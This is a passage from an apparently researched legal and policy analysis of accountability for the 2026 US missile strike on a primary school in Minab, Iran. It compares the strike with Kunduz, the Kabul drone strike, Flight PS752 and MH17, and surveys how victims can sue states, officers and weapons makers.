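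Maven may also have contributed simply by making targets easy to produce. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said on 26 November that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. On that view, the commanders who set the pace are more responsible than the software.

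### What another check could have caught

People were involved in the targeting at Minab, and the attack would have satisfied a rule that only required someone to approve each target. An approver would have needed information outside the target folder to catch the error. CNN reported that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance, and that images from December 2025 clearly showed people playing in the yard.

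| Possible check | What it would have shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the target folder again | A building on a naval base | Approval |
| Comparing images from 2013 and 2016 | A new fence and a separate entrance | Doubt, and probably a closer look |
| Looking at an image from December 2025 | People playing in a schoolyard | Rejection, or at least a delay |
| Searching for the site online | A school | Rejection, or at least a delay |
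| Confirming the coordinates before launch | The coordinates the planners had chosen | Approval |

Semafor similarly wrote that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they had compared new images with old ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

A check at a desk the week before would have been more useful than one in the last minutes, because the ship's crew and the missile's controllers relied on the same outdated record. There was one more chance to catch the error between the first missile and the next, if somebody was watching from above and could see children. Orenstein wants investigators to find out whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

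### Whether there was time

Some critics of the last check argue that it fails mainly because people have too little time. CNN's sources partly support this, since they describe analysts who could not update every target before the war. But those analysts lacked working hours, whereas the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to react and thought a missile was coming at them. The school had stood beside the base for a decade and posed no threat.

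American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Assuming an analyst needs ten minutes to find and look at a recent image of each one, checking 1,000 targets would have taken roughly 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which seven or eight people could check in eight-hour shifts.

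Ten minutes would not be enough for some targets. A warehouse looks much the same from above whether it holds rifles or food, and a mobile launcher may have left before the image arrives. A painted sports field is much easier to recognise. The calculation also assumes that recent images exist, as they did for Minab.

If even twenty analysts were too few, the commanders could have left targets with old records off the first day's list. Suppose 300 fixed targets had records more than five years old, and 1% of these buildings had since become civilian. One analyst would need 50 hours to check them all and would find about three buildings that the army must not attack. Holding back the other 297 for a few days might let the enemy empty some of them. That is a real military disadvantage, but it hardly justifies skipping the check when the attacker has chosen the date of the war.

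The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence that human checks fail for lack of time, since the people in charge apparently had time for a useful check and decided to go ahead without it. The strike supports the case for better checks. It also supports the case for holding commanders answerable, because senior officers made the crucial decision early and away from the fighting. A single disaster can't show how often such checks succeed, because cases in which an analyst removes a school from a target list don't make the news.

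### Staff cuts and possible repairs

The Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation lists a "gutted civilian-protection office" among the causes of the strike. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that one office lost about 90% of its budget and staff in the 18 months before the war, and that CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team shrank from ten people to one. These figures still need confirmation from an official source.

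It is hard to tell how much these cuts contributed. The CENTCOM team reviewed strikes after they happened and looked for patterns, so a full team would probably not have prevented a strike on a school on the first morning. It could have helped find out quickly whether missiles were hitting other wrong buildings because of old records. Specialists who map schools and hospitals before a war begins would have had a better chance of preventing the strike, if the targeting staff had listened to them.

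Some targeting experts want more automation, The Decoder reports, with software that compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents along these lines. The comparison might well have flagged the school, and it would cost very little. But both databases already carried notices that the records needed updating, and commanders reportedly went ahead anyway. Another flag will make little difference if they can ignore it as easily. CENTCOM could instead have its software withhold the coordinates of any target with an expired record until a named officer has confirmed what the building is now.

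### Mistake, negligence or recklessness

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That is probably true in the sense that nobody wanted to kill schoolchildren, but it does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

Orenstein asks separately whether the strike violated the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. He thinks that failing to check a fixed building against current images probably breached the duty to take precautions. He doubts that the strike was a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge. The American war crimes statute would not help much in a prosecution either, because it requires intentional harm and excludes collateral damage.

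In September the UN mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the website Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone writes that the Americans intentionally targeted the school building. This means they aimed at the building, not that they knew children were inside.

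The mission and Orenstein disagree mainly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, April 2026) argued that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it. The experts' letter took a similar view, and Marta Bo has long argued that courts should accept recklessness in trials over autonomous weapons. She also objects to the word "mistake" being used for failures throughout a targeting system, and her objection applies closely to Minab.

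The evidence for recklessness has grown stronger since Orenstein wrote in March, when he knew of an outdated record but not of any warning to commanders. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders were warned that records on Iranian targets were out of date and used them anyway. The precaution they skipped would also have taken little effort, which makes the risk harder to justify.

The defence would reply that a notice on hundreds of records reveals very little about any single building. In the earlier example of 300 old records, each building has a 1% chance of having become civilian. A commander who approves one strike takes a small risk of hitting a civilian building, but one who approves all 300 has a 95% chance of striking at least one. Whether the commander was aware of a substantial risk therefore depends on whether the court looks at the single strike or at the decision to use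 the whole list. The second approach seems fairer here, because the reported decision was about the records in general.

The mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole, and it had no power to convict anyone. A criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. If the officer who saw the notices did not approve the strike, and the officer who approved it never saw them, the court might find nobody guilty. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so that court could take up the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

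### The case for dereliction charges

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge, because a court-martial would not need proof that anyone meant to hit a school. The duty comes from American targeting doctrine, which requires staff to confirm that a target is a lawful military objective and to use current information. The notices in the databases would help prove that staff knew of this duty.

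Orenstein adds that prosecutors must tie the failure to a specific individual. The reporting suggests several candidates, and each has a possible defence.

| Person | Possible failure | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA analyst in charge of the record | Left the old classification in place | Superiors gave priority to other targets; a civilian analyst is outside the military code |
| The CENTCOM officer who drew up the coordinates | Did not compare the record with a current image | Commanders had accepted the use of old records |
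| The military lawyer | Did not ask how old the information was | The file described a lawful target |
| The commander who approved the use of old records | Disregarded the notices | Had authority to accept the risk |
| Officials who demanded more targets | Left analysts too little time | Gave no order about this building; civilian officials are outside the military code |

The case against the commander looks strongest if the notices were binding, meaning that a rule required staff to update each record before use and he had no power to waive it. He would then have knowingly failed to perform a duty. If the rule let him accept old records when time was short, his decision could be terrible without being an offence. The public does not know which is true.

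A prosecutor might find the CENTCOM officer easier to convict, because the coordinates can be clearly traced to the person who drew them up. Convicting only that officer would repeat the pattern Madeleine Elish described at Three Mile Island, where the people closest to the failure took the blame for decisions made above them. The officer may deserve some punishment for not looking at a photograph, but punishing no one else would not discourage future commanders from using old records.

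Orenstein himself calls the failure "systemic rather than individual" when he discusses the lawyers. This weakens his case for a court-martial, since dereliction is an offence that one person commits, but it does not weaken the case against the state. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also treat the breach and the accountability for it separately. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published on 17 November, examines whether the strike violated the law of war. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published a day later, takes up American accountability under that law.

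### What has happened to those involved

A preliminary American inquiry found within weeks that US forces were probably responsible. One CNN source said the military understood within days that outdated intelligence was the cause. The Pentagon nevertheless opened a further investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Shalev reports that on 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

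Pressure on the Pentagon to publish the findings from its probe of the strike has so far achieved little. In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was "no closer to getting answers" about who was responsible. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that members of Congress wanted to see the results. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

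It is unclear whether anyone has been punished. The Reuters report of 17 September mentions no reprimand, criminal charge or lawsuit over the strike, but the armed forces can discipline an officer without announcing it. Military prosecutors also still have time to bring a charge of dereliction, since the usual five-year limit would run out in February 2031.

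## Who has been disciplined or tried after mistaken attacks

Four older cases have gone further than the inquiry into the Minab strike. In each, people killed civilians they had apparently mistaken for an enemy, and investigators later identified some of the attackers.

| Attack | People identified | Main finding | Penalty | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 16 American service members, names withheld | Breaches of the law of war and the rules of engagement, but no war crime | Loss of command, reprimands, counselling, retraining | American generals |
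| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 22 people directly involved, names withheld | No breach of the law | None | Two American generals and the Secretary of Defense |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Ten Iranian service members, names withheld | A missile commander fired against orders | One to 13 years in prison | An Iranian military court |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | Four men, named | Three guilty of murder, one acquitted | Life imprisonment, imposed in their absence | A Dutch civilian court |

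### The Kunduz hospital

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The charity Doctors Without Borders ran the hospital and had sent its coordinates to the Americans a few days before. Investigators counted 30 dead, and the charity later counted 42.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute. The crew were looking for a government compound that the Taliban had supposedly taken. They had moved the aircraft to avoid a missile and could no longer locate targets precisely, so the coordinates they entered led to an empty field. They settled on a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for a year, and at least 35 people had received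 its location by email. But the crew had taken off early without a briefing, and a communications failure kept the list from reaching them.

The officer commanding the American ground troops authorised the attack from a police compound, where he could see neither building. He said he was defending an Afghan convoy under fire, but the convoy was about nine kilometres from its destination and under no threat. The crew could see the convoy on their sensors. They had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and seen nine people walking about, none visibly armed. One crew member said the soldier relaying the commander's instructions was "being very vague".

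The investigators concluded that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement and called his account "internally inconsistent, implausible". They also found that neither he nor the aircraft's commander had distinguished civilians from fighters and that the crew had not taken feasible precautions.

No one was tried for the U.S. airstrike on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the generals chose these measures because the errors were unintentional, equipment had failed, and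 a reprimand can do lasting damage to an officer's career. It adds that people typically reserve the label "war crimes" for intentional acts. A Human Rights Watch researcher, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon releases report on Kunduz hospital bombing*, replied that recklessness can be enough for an act to be a war crime.

That dispute does not explain why there was no court-martial, because disobeying orders is an offence under Article 92 of the American military code, whether or not it is also a war crime, and rules of engagement are orders. Prosecutors might have had good reasons to hesitate, since a court-martial needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the investigators needed only the greater weight of the evidence, and much of the evidence was classified. But the generals' public explanation was mainly that nobody had meant to hit a hospital, which does not answer the allegation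 that an officer knowingly broke the rules of engagement.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, dealt with twelve of the sixteen people himself. His own investigators had found that staff at every level, including his headquarters, knew or should have known where the hospital was. He also replaced the chief investigator's recommendations on discipline with a list of people whose conduct commanders should consider. The original recommendations are blacked out in the published report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigator wanted harsher action. Doctors Without Borders (2016) thought the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths and the loss of the hospital.

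### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, an American drone fired on a white Toyota in the city. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. American staff had followed the car for eight hours and mistaken Ahmadi's movements for preparations for another attack.

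The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath about the Kabul drone strike. He found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). At a briefing covered in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, none of them criminally negligent. He left discipline to the chain of command.

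Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted recommendations from two generals, none of which dealt with punishment. The generals were Kenneth McKenzie, whose Central Command had carried out the strike, and Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command. Austin's spokesman ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

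The failure in Kabul resembled the one in Kunduz, since people watched a target for a long time and still misjudged it. The main difference is that in Kunduz the investigators could point to rules that the ground commander had broken. In Kabul the rules allowed a strike on an imminent threat, and the staff believed they had found one. An officer is therefore safer from discipline under rules that leave more to judgement, even if the judgement is just as bad.

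Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* rejects the idea that these were simply honest mistakes of the moment. A soldier at a checkpoint who fires on a speeding car has seconds to decide, whereas a team does a good deal of analysis before a drone strike. This argument is fair for most of the eight hours, when somebody could have been assigned to argue that Ahmadi was harmless, but less fair for the end. Said told reporters that the video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily have missed the child.

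If a process failed and no operator was negligent, the next question is who was in charge of the process. Said recommended reviewing the procedures for checking whether civilians are present, but nobody seems to have been held accountable for the old procedures.

### Charges over friendly fire

American commanders have sometimes brought charges over mistaken attacks, but the best-known cases involved friendly troops. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. A court-martial tried one officer, who had supervised controllers aboard a radar aircraft, for dereliction of duty and acquitted him. In 2002 an American pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped that charge, and a general found him guilty of dereliction without a trial, reprimanded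 him and took about $5,700 of his pay.

A mistaken attack can lead to a dereliction charge. Whether it does may depend partly on who died, since the Canadian government could put more pressure on the US government than families in Kunduz could.

### Flight PS752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew of a mobile missile launcher had not realigned it properly after moving it, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from the wrong direction.

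In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the 2020 downing of a Ukrainian jet. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the missile launcher's commander received 13 years, of which he would have to serve ten, and the others received one to three years. According to the judiciary's account in Al-Monitor's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* (2023), the commander fired two missiles without authorisation and "contrary to orders". The judiciary accepted that he wrongly believed the aircraft was hostile.

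Iran thus imposed a long prison sentence for an honest misidentification combined with a breach of orders, while the American generals had used administrative penalties for similar failings in Kunduz. But the Iranian sentence is hard to regard as accountability. Human Rights Watch said the trial lacked any transparency, and the victims' families, quoted in *Families Of Flight PS752 Victims Criticize Iran's Judiciary For 'Show Trial'*, complained of closed sessions. The judiciary's report named none of the ten, and outsiders cannot check whether the convicted men did what the court said.

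The families also objected that the court had punished only a few low-ranking officers, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian air defense officer sentenced to 13 years for downing Ukrainian plane* reports. Senior officials had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when their air defences were expecting an attack. Blaming a launcher commander who broke orders draws attention away from that decision.

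### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch, and Ukraine transferred its right to prosecute to the Netherlands. Dutch prosecutors charged four men connected with the separatist forces. Coynash (2022) points out in *Three life sentences and confirmation that Russia should be on trial* that nobody alleged that any of the four had fired the missile.

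The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains how the judges could still convict three of the accused of murder. They first had to decide whether the men had combatant immunity, which protects soldiers in a war between states from being punished for acts of war that the law of war permits. The court held that the war was international because Russia had overall control of the separatists. But fighters like these have immunity only if they belong to a state's side and that state accepts responsibility for them. According to a lawyer's account from the courtroom in Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022), the men could not claim immunity because both they and Russia denied that Russia controlled the separatists or took part in the war.

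The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft. For a regular soldier, that mistake might have been a complete defence. It did not help these men, because without immunity they had no right to shoot down a military aircraft either. Killing a military crew would also have been murder, so the mistake affected only who the victims were. The judges inferred the intention to kill from the weapon, because a Buk is designed to destroy aircraft and needs a trained crew and considerable preparation.

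The court then examined what each man had contributed.

- **Sergey Dubinskiy**, the separatists' head of military intelligence, directed the launcher's move to the area from which it fired. The court convicted him.
- **Leonid Kharchenko**, who led a fighting unit, escorted and guarded the launcher on Dubinskiy's orders. The court convicted him as well.
- **Igor Girkin** was the separatists' defence minister and military commander. The District Court of The Hague (2022) convicted him "as functional perpetrator".
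- **Oleg Pulatov**, a deputy of Dubinskiy's, knew about the launcher, but prosecutors did not prove that he had contributed to its use. The court acquitted him.

Under Dutch law, a functional perpetrator is someone who commits a crime through the acts of others. He must have had the power to decide whether the acts took place and must have accepted them. Dutch judges developed the idea for businesses in a 1954 case about a trader whose employee had filled in false export forms. Girkin had the power to decide whether his forces used the launcher, and the court found that he accepted its use. Pulatov's acquittal shows that knowing about a weapon is not enough to make someone guilty of a crime committed with it.

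Much of this reasoning would still apply if software had fired the missile. Dubinskiy would still have sent the launcher to the field, and Girkin would still have allowed it. The court never established who ordered the launch or why, and did not need to. A court could therefore convict people who deployed an autonomous weapon even if prosecutors did not show that anyone chose the particular target.

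The reasoning on intent would not apply to a regular army. A colonel who deploys an autonomous air-defence system in a war between states has combatant immunity for lawful attacks, so it matters a great deal that she expected it to fire only at military aircraft. If it shot down an airliner, the prosecutor would have to prove that she intended to attack civilians or, under some laws, that she was reckless. The judgment is a useful precedent against fighters whose state disowns them, but a weak one against regular army officers.

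The convicted men received life sentences and had to pay the victims' relatives 16 million euros between them, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, in Life Sentences*. None of them attended the trial or appealed, and Coynash thought they would almost certainly never serve their sentences. In 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that Russia had broken the treaty rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths, again without deciding exactly who had fired.

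### How often anyone is punished

These four cases probably give too favourable an impression of accountability, because they are famous and governments were under pressure to act. Armed forces do not publish the figures needed to calculate how often a mistaken attack leads to punishment. The largest set of records comes from The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (December 2021), which drew on more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. None of them included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

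Some people may have been disciplined without these documents showing it. Assessors mainly had to judge whether a report of casualties was credible, in many cases they concluded that it was not, and a commander could have recorded a reprimand in a separate file. But if discipline had been common, some trace of it should have turned up in 1,300 documents.

The US Navy also punished nobody after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the Pentagon's handling of a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, which journalists, not the military, had revealed. A new inquiry in 2022 again led to no individual discipline.

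### The case for sparing honest mistakes

Armed forces have several reasons for leniency. Investigators have months to study a decision that the people involved made in minutes, and they already know how it turned out. The Pentagon made this point about Kabul. Soldiers who fear prison may also hesitate when their comrades really are under attack. And some errors involve many people, as Said found in the Kabul case.

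The argument from candour is that people report mistakes more honestly if they don't expect punishment. After an aircraft accident, the American armed forces usually run a safety inquiry in which they promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say to discipline anyone. A separate legal inquiry gathers its own evidence. The armed forces could do the same after a mistaken attack. The need for candour therefore justifies protecting what witnesses say in the safety inquiry, but not dropping the legal inquiry.

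Honest reports from subordinates are also of limited use if senior officers don't pass them on. According to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, analysts believed within three hours of the Kabul strike that three children were dead. That day, Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. The Pentagon admitted the mistake almost three weeks later, after The New York Times had investigated. As far as the documents show, the analysts had not hidden anything from their superiors out of fear.

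The reasons for leniency are persuasive for someone who followed the rules and misread ambiguous information. They are much less persuasive for the ground commander in Kunduz if he invoked self-defence for an attack he knew was not self-defence, because he would have chosen to break a rule as well as being mistaken about the building.

### Whether punishment changes conduct

No study seems to have compared units that punish mistaken attacks with units that do not, so the evidence on deterrence is indirect. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. If so, a rare long sentence like the one in Tehran should deter less than frequent small penalties. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that the International Criminal Court appeared to reduce deliberate killings of civilians by governments and by some rebel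 groups. But the threat of punishment can prevent a mistaken killing only if it makes people check more carefully.

There is better evidence that new orders and procedures help. In 2009 the American general commanding international forces in Afghanistan restricted air strikes on houses. The United Nations counted 552 civilians killed in air strikes by international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of American troops was rising. The restriction was probably not the only cause of the decline. An analyst who worked with those forces argues in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that armies reduce harm to civilians by studying its causes in detail, and that the Pentagon did not pursue existing solutions.

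After the Kunduz attack, the headquarters in Kabul made a change of this kind by requiring planners to consult the no-strike list when they drew up an operation, which they had not had to do before. The requirement was in place by 25 October 2015, about three weeks after the attack and months before the Pentagon announced any punishments.

But procedures work only while commanders follow them. The Pentagon expanded its staff for protecting civilians after the Kabul strike but reportedly cut it before the Minab strike, when commanders also ignored warnings about old records. Punishment may therefore matter most for making officers follow the procedures that prevent mistakes.

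### Weapons without a crew

Human crews carried out all four attacks, and they could question an order as well as misunderstand it. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew asked several times what they were supposed to hit, and those exchanges later helped investigators judge the ground commander. A drone that matches a truck to a stored profile would not send such questions, so its commander might never receive a warning that investigators could later use to show what he knew.

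When a weapon has no crew, armed forces lose the people they find easiest to punish. The Iranian court gave its heaviest sentence to the commander of the launcher, and several of the Americans disciplined over Kunduz had been aboard the aircraft. The people who remain may each have had only a small part in the attack, as in Kabul, where nobody faced a penalty. On this evidence, armed forces that investigate themselves will punish fewer people once weapons choose their own targets, unless they change how they assign responsibility.

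In both the Kunduz and PS752 cases, punishment followed when investigators could identify a rule that someone had broken. This supports writing specific duties into the orders for autonomous weapons, because investigators could then show a breach without reconstructing what the commander believed about each vehicle.

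## Whether victims can sue

Victims of a mistaken attack can sue the state that carried it out, the person who ordered it or the company that built the weapon, without the army's permission. American courts reject almost every suit over combat without examining the mistake. Dutch courts have been more willing to examine such attacks, and in 2022 one ruled against the government because the government could not explain why its aircraft had bombed a family compound.

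### The United States as defendant

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over many injuries that careless officials cause. One exception covers claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime. Another covers claims that arise in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if someone made the careless decision in the United States. A family from Minab therefore could not avoid the foreign-country exception by showing that the analyst who left the school on the target list worked in Washington.

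The leading case on the combat exception arose after the USS Vincennes, whose crew had misread their own data, shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. Relatives of the dead brought more than one suit. In *Nejad v. United States*, the families of four passengers sued the government and twelve defence contractors. The trial judge, Tashima, dismissed the suit under the political question doctrine, by which courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress.

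On appeal in a separate suit by other relatives, the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) rejected that reasoning but still ended the case. The judges thought courts were able to review military decisions that injure civilians, but held that the combat exception applied. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt's opinion described months of clashes in which American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms and sank or damaged six naval vessels, and the court treated organised fighting on that scale as a time of war. Its main reason for applying the exception was that liability makes people cautious, and Congress probably did not want sailors to be cautious in battle. The judges added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately, so better evidence of carelessness would not have helped the families.

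Other American courts still use the political question doctrine. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said this was a mistake, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide who was right, because that would mean second-guessing the President's choice of target. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by the bin Ali Jaber family over a drone strike in Yemen that killed two of their relatives. The family had also sued Germany, because the United States runs such missions through its base at Ramstein. According to ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences*, a German appeal court accepted in 2019 that Germany has a duty to protect people at risk from those strikes, but a higher court overturned the ruling a year later. The Constitutional Court rejected the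 family's complaint in 2025.

American judges might find it easier to examine an error by an autonomous weapon, since they could ask whether the software worked without asking whether the President chose the right enemy. But that argument deals only with the political question doctrine, and the combat exception would still apply.

### Dutch courts and the burden of proof

In June 2007, during fighting with the Taliban in Afghanistan's Chora valley, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound at night, destroying it and killing 18 people. Survivors and relatives sued. The government said the Taliban had been firing from the compound, but according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*, the last report of fire from roughly that direction was about 15 hours old, and nobody had logged it. The government then argued that better intelligence must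 have existed, although nobody could find it.

The District Court of The Hague did not accept this. It held that when a claimant says a building was civilian, the state must show on what basis a "reasonable commander" could have considered it a military target, and must verify the target again if many hours have passed. The government lost because it could not prove that its commander had good reason to think the compound was a lawful target, though the judges did not rule out that it had been one. The government did not appeal, and it paid compensation.

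The United States would find it very hard to pass this test for Minab. Some of the records its commanders relied on were ten years old, and the Dutch judges thought 15 hours was too long. The test would also suit autonomous weapons. If a state's drone hit a bus, the state would have to produce the drone's test results, the target profile and whatever the commander knew about traffic on the road, and the passengers' families would not have to work out how the software failed.

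The larger Dutch case is still undecided. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians by the government's count and at least 85 according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. Here the aircraft hit the intended building, but the claimants argue that the military should have foreseen the second explosion. An official commission found in January 2025 that, contrary to earlier assurances, nobody had run computer simulations or commissioned expert analysis of that risk.

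The government argued that it could not show the court its evidence because most of it was classified American information, according to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*. In January 2024 the court still ordered the government to support its claim that it could not have known civilians would be hit, and left different judges to decide whether it could withhold the material. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) reports that the minister travelled to Hawija in January 2026 to apologise in person, but maintained that the attack was lawful. A ministry memo described the suit as pending in July, and the claimants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira had announced no judgment by 27 November, more than eleven years after the attack.

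Victims also have to know whose aircraft attacked them. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* describes another Dutch case, about air strikes in Iraq in January 2015, in which the claimants asked for documents. The court refused because they had not shown it was plausible that Dutch aircraft were involved, which is what they hoped to learn from the documents. People hit by a small drone would often face the same difficulty, because several armies in a coalition may be flying the same kind.

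### The German cases over Kunduz

On the night of 3 September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein asked the crews of two American jets to bomb two fuel tankers near Kunduz, six years before the American attack on the hospital in that city. The Taliban had hijacked the tankers and got them stuck in a riverbed. An informant repeatedly said that only insurgents were there, but most of the people around the tankers were civilians, and more than 90 of them died, according to Dürr and Talmon (2021), in *German Constitutional Court affirms that only States can bring claims for compensation*.

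The relatives lost in every German court. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice gave two reasons. It held that German law on the liability of officials does not cover foreigners harmed by German forces fighting abroad. It also found that Klein had done nothing wrong, because a commander must be judged on what he knew or should have known at the time, and Klein had used the sources he had. The judges saw no need for him to have the jets fly low first as a warning, although the pilots had suggested it.

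Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the relatives' complaint in its *Order of 18 November 2020* (2020). It agreed that international law gives individuals no claim to compensation for violations of the law of war. But it doubted that courts may refuse every claim over German operations abroad, because German authorities must respect fundamental rights there too. A future claimant with better facts might therefore get further, unless parliament rules out such claims. DW's *Top court rules Germany not liable over Kunduz airstrike* reports that the court left lawmakers free to do so.

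One father who lost two sons, aged eight and twelve, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the quality of Germany's criminal investigation, not about compensation. The court ruled against him in February 2021. In ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility*, his lawyers regretted that the judges had not rebuked the German military's secrecy.

The Dutch and German courts both judged commanders by what they could know at the time. The important difference was which side lost when the evidence was thin. The claim in Bonn failed because nobody could show that Klein knew about the civilians, while the claim in The Hague succeeded because the state could not show why the compound was a target. Germany might still have won under the Dutch approach because it had a record of the informant's reports, but a state that had lost its records or never kept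 any would not have won.

### The person who gave the order

Suing the officer is usually the option least likely to succeed. If an American official was doing their job when the harm occurred, a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant instead, and the exceptions for combat and foreign countries then defeat the claim. The law does not bar suits over violations of the Constitution, but in 2014 a federal judge dismissed one against senior officials over drone strikes in Yemen that killed three American citizens, one of them aged 16. The judge found that Congress had created no remedy for such a case. A foreigner abroad would have even less legal basis for a suit.

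In Germany the state normally takes over an official's liability. Foreign officers are also protected from lawsuits. Ismail Ziada, a Dutch-Palestinian, sued two Israeli commanders in The Hague over the 2014 bombing of his family's home in Gaza, which killed six of his relatives. In 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the commanders had immunity because they had acted on behalf of their state.

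Protecting officers from personal lawsuits is defensible. Few officers could pay for a destroyed apartment block, and those who risked losing their homes over every decision might refuse to make any. The protection becomes unfair only when victims cannot sue the state either, as in the United States.

### The company that made the weapon

American law gives manufacturers a defence that goes back to a helicopter crash. A Marine pilot drowned because he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outwards, as the government's contract required. His father sued the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from a claim about a design defect if it meets three conditions:

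1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

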